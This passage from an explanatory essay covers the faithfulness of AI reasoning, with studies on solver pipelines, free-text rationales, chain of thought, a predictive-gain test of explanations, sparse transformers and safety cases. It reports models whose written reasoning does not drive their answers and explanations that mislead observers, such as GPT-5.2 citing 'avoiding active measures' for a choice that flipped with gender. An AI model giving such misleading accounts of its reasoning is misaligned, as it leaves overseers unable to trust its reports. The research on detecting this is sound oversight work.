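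*Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Even when the formulation is wrong, the answer still follows from the program, but the program then represents a different problem. Newer systems still have this weakness. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) also uses a solver for inference, and because the language model can mistranslate the problem, it adds a stage that relaxes the logic and looks for where the reasoning chain breaks.

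### Explanations that are not enough to answer from

Many questions don't translate into code. For these, one network can write an explanation in English and a second can answer from the explanation alone. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, found that this pipeline suits reasoning tasks poorly. In one example, the question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. The second network has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing the question.

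To measure the problem, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one network on human-written explanations alone and another on the same explanations together with the question.

| Task | Explanation alone | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| Logical relation between two sentences | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Common-sense questions, three choices | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Common-sense questions, five choices | 68.6% | 80.8% |

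Performance dropped only slightly on the first task, probably because its annotators were told to write explanations that stand on their own. The common-sense explanations were meant to complement the question, as explanations between people usually do.

Explanations from the pipeline's own first network were much less useful. The second network answered only 45.5% of the five-choice questions correctly from them, compared with 53.2% from explanations by a network trained to give the answer and the explanation together. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a network can't explain an answer without first working out, at least implicitly, which answer to explain.

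A thin explanation doesn't give the pipeline's second network enough information to answer, but if the explanation is complete enough to settle the question, the first network has probably already worked out the answer. The networks were small by current standards. A modern language model would write fuller explanations, which would fix the first problem but lead to the second.

### When the written steps have to do the work

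Ordinary written reasoning, or chain of thought, lacks even the pipeline's guarantee. As *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) points out, the final answer depends on both the question and the reasoning, so the model can answer from the question and ignore what it wrote. In an example from Lyu and colleagues about a boy selling his toys, the reasoning ends with a total of $200, but the model answers 0, a number that appears nowhere in the reasoning.

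The steps must matter, though, if the model can't solve the problem without them. Codex got 19.6% of the school maths problems right when it answered directly and 63.3% when it wrote out its reasoning, so at least 43.7 percentage points, or more than two thirds of its correct answers, depended on the writing. On the general-knowledge questions, its accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 72.5%, so the writing may have made a difference to as few as one correct answer in eight.

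A result like this holds only for one model on one kind of task, because a stronger model might solve the same maths problems without writing anything. It also doesn't show that the steps affect the answer through their plain meaning. And if a model's answer is already fixed before it starts writing, as Cox and colleagues' probes suggested, the steps may not be needed.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests measuring which tasks correlate with faithful reasoning, but warns that this can take a lot of computation. It argues that written reasoning used as an explanation in a critical domain should come with measurements and validation tests, whatever the task.

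### Judging explanations by what they help predict

One such test needs no bottleneck. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, gives an observer a model's answer to one question and asks for its answer to a similar one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

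If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions were about real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and the two records in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains from 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same when the observers read the model's reasoning instead of the explanation it gives to users.

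Explanations from a different model that gave the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This is good evidence that a model's own explanations contain something specific to that model, not just generally sensible reasoning about heart disease.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest model and between about 6% and 9% for the larger commercial ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight, killing four men rather than four women, and its explanation was that it avoids active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. But most misleading explanations didn't involve protected characteristics. In the income questions, a change in education raised the risk of a misleading explanation by about 40%, while changes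 in sex, race or age made almost no difference.

This criterion has an advantage for oversight over a guarantee about one module, because it tests the whole system on the kind of question a supervisor would ask, such as what the system would have done if the patient were older. But even with a gain of 37%, most of the observers' errors remain. The result is also an average over nearby, ordinary cases, so it gives little assurance about unusual ones.

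### Networks with no opaque part

Another approach is to make the network itself readable, without a bottleneck. In a sparse-weight transformer, training forces most of the language model's connections to zero, so each unit takes input from only a few others. Researchers might then be able to trace a result back step by step. If a selector were built this way, they might be able to see why it picked "acting is superb", which guarantees about the predictor can't explain.

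*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* considers such designs promising, though it notes that an interpretable network can still reason unfaithfully. When it does, people can find the spurious steps and see what produced them. However, performance falls as the weights or activations become sparser. Matching an ordinary model would take a much larger sparse one, which the paper calls impractical for modern language models. For now, developers have to choose between a capable system with an opaque module and a more readable but less capable one.

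### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A bottleneck can contribute to one, as with the household robot in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. A user asks the robot to throw away a spilled coke and bring something to clean with. The language model translates this request into a goal, which is to have the coke in the trash and a sponge with the user, and a planner turns the goal into actions. The robot can only find things, pick them up and put them down.

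| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The robot will only find, pick up and put down objects | The planner and the robot's fixed list of actions |
| A completed plan achieves the written goal | The planner |
| The written goal is what the user wanted | Tests of the language model, or a person who checks each goal |
| The language model chose the goal only because of the request | Nothing in the design |

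The first two claims hold however the language model chose the goal, because they are true of every goal it could write. In general, a property that holds for every possible content of the readable step holds for the whole system, and nobody needs to understand the module that wrote the step. Such a partial guarantee rules out whole classes of accident, and when something does go wrong, engineers can tell whether to repair the translation or the planner.

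The third claim is different because if the language model wrote that the user's phone should be in the trash, the planner would carry this out flawlessly. A safety case therefore needs separate evidence about the translation, from situations like those in which people will use the robot. The same applies to a concept bottleneck that refuses any request it scores as "about weapons". The developer can claim that it always refuses when the score is high. To claim that it always refuses requests about weapons, the developer also needs tests showing that the score is high for such requests, including those with unfamiliar wording.

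A person's approval of each step counts as evidence only if that person could notice a mistake. Anyone can compare "the phone should be in the trash" with what the user asked for, but very few people could check 112 scores for a bird or would question a density of 0.6 for a pear.
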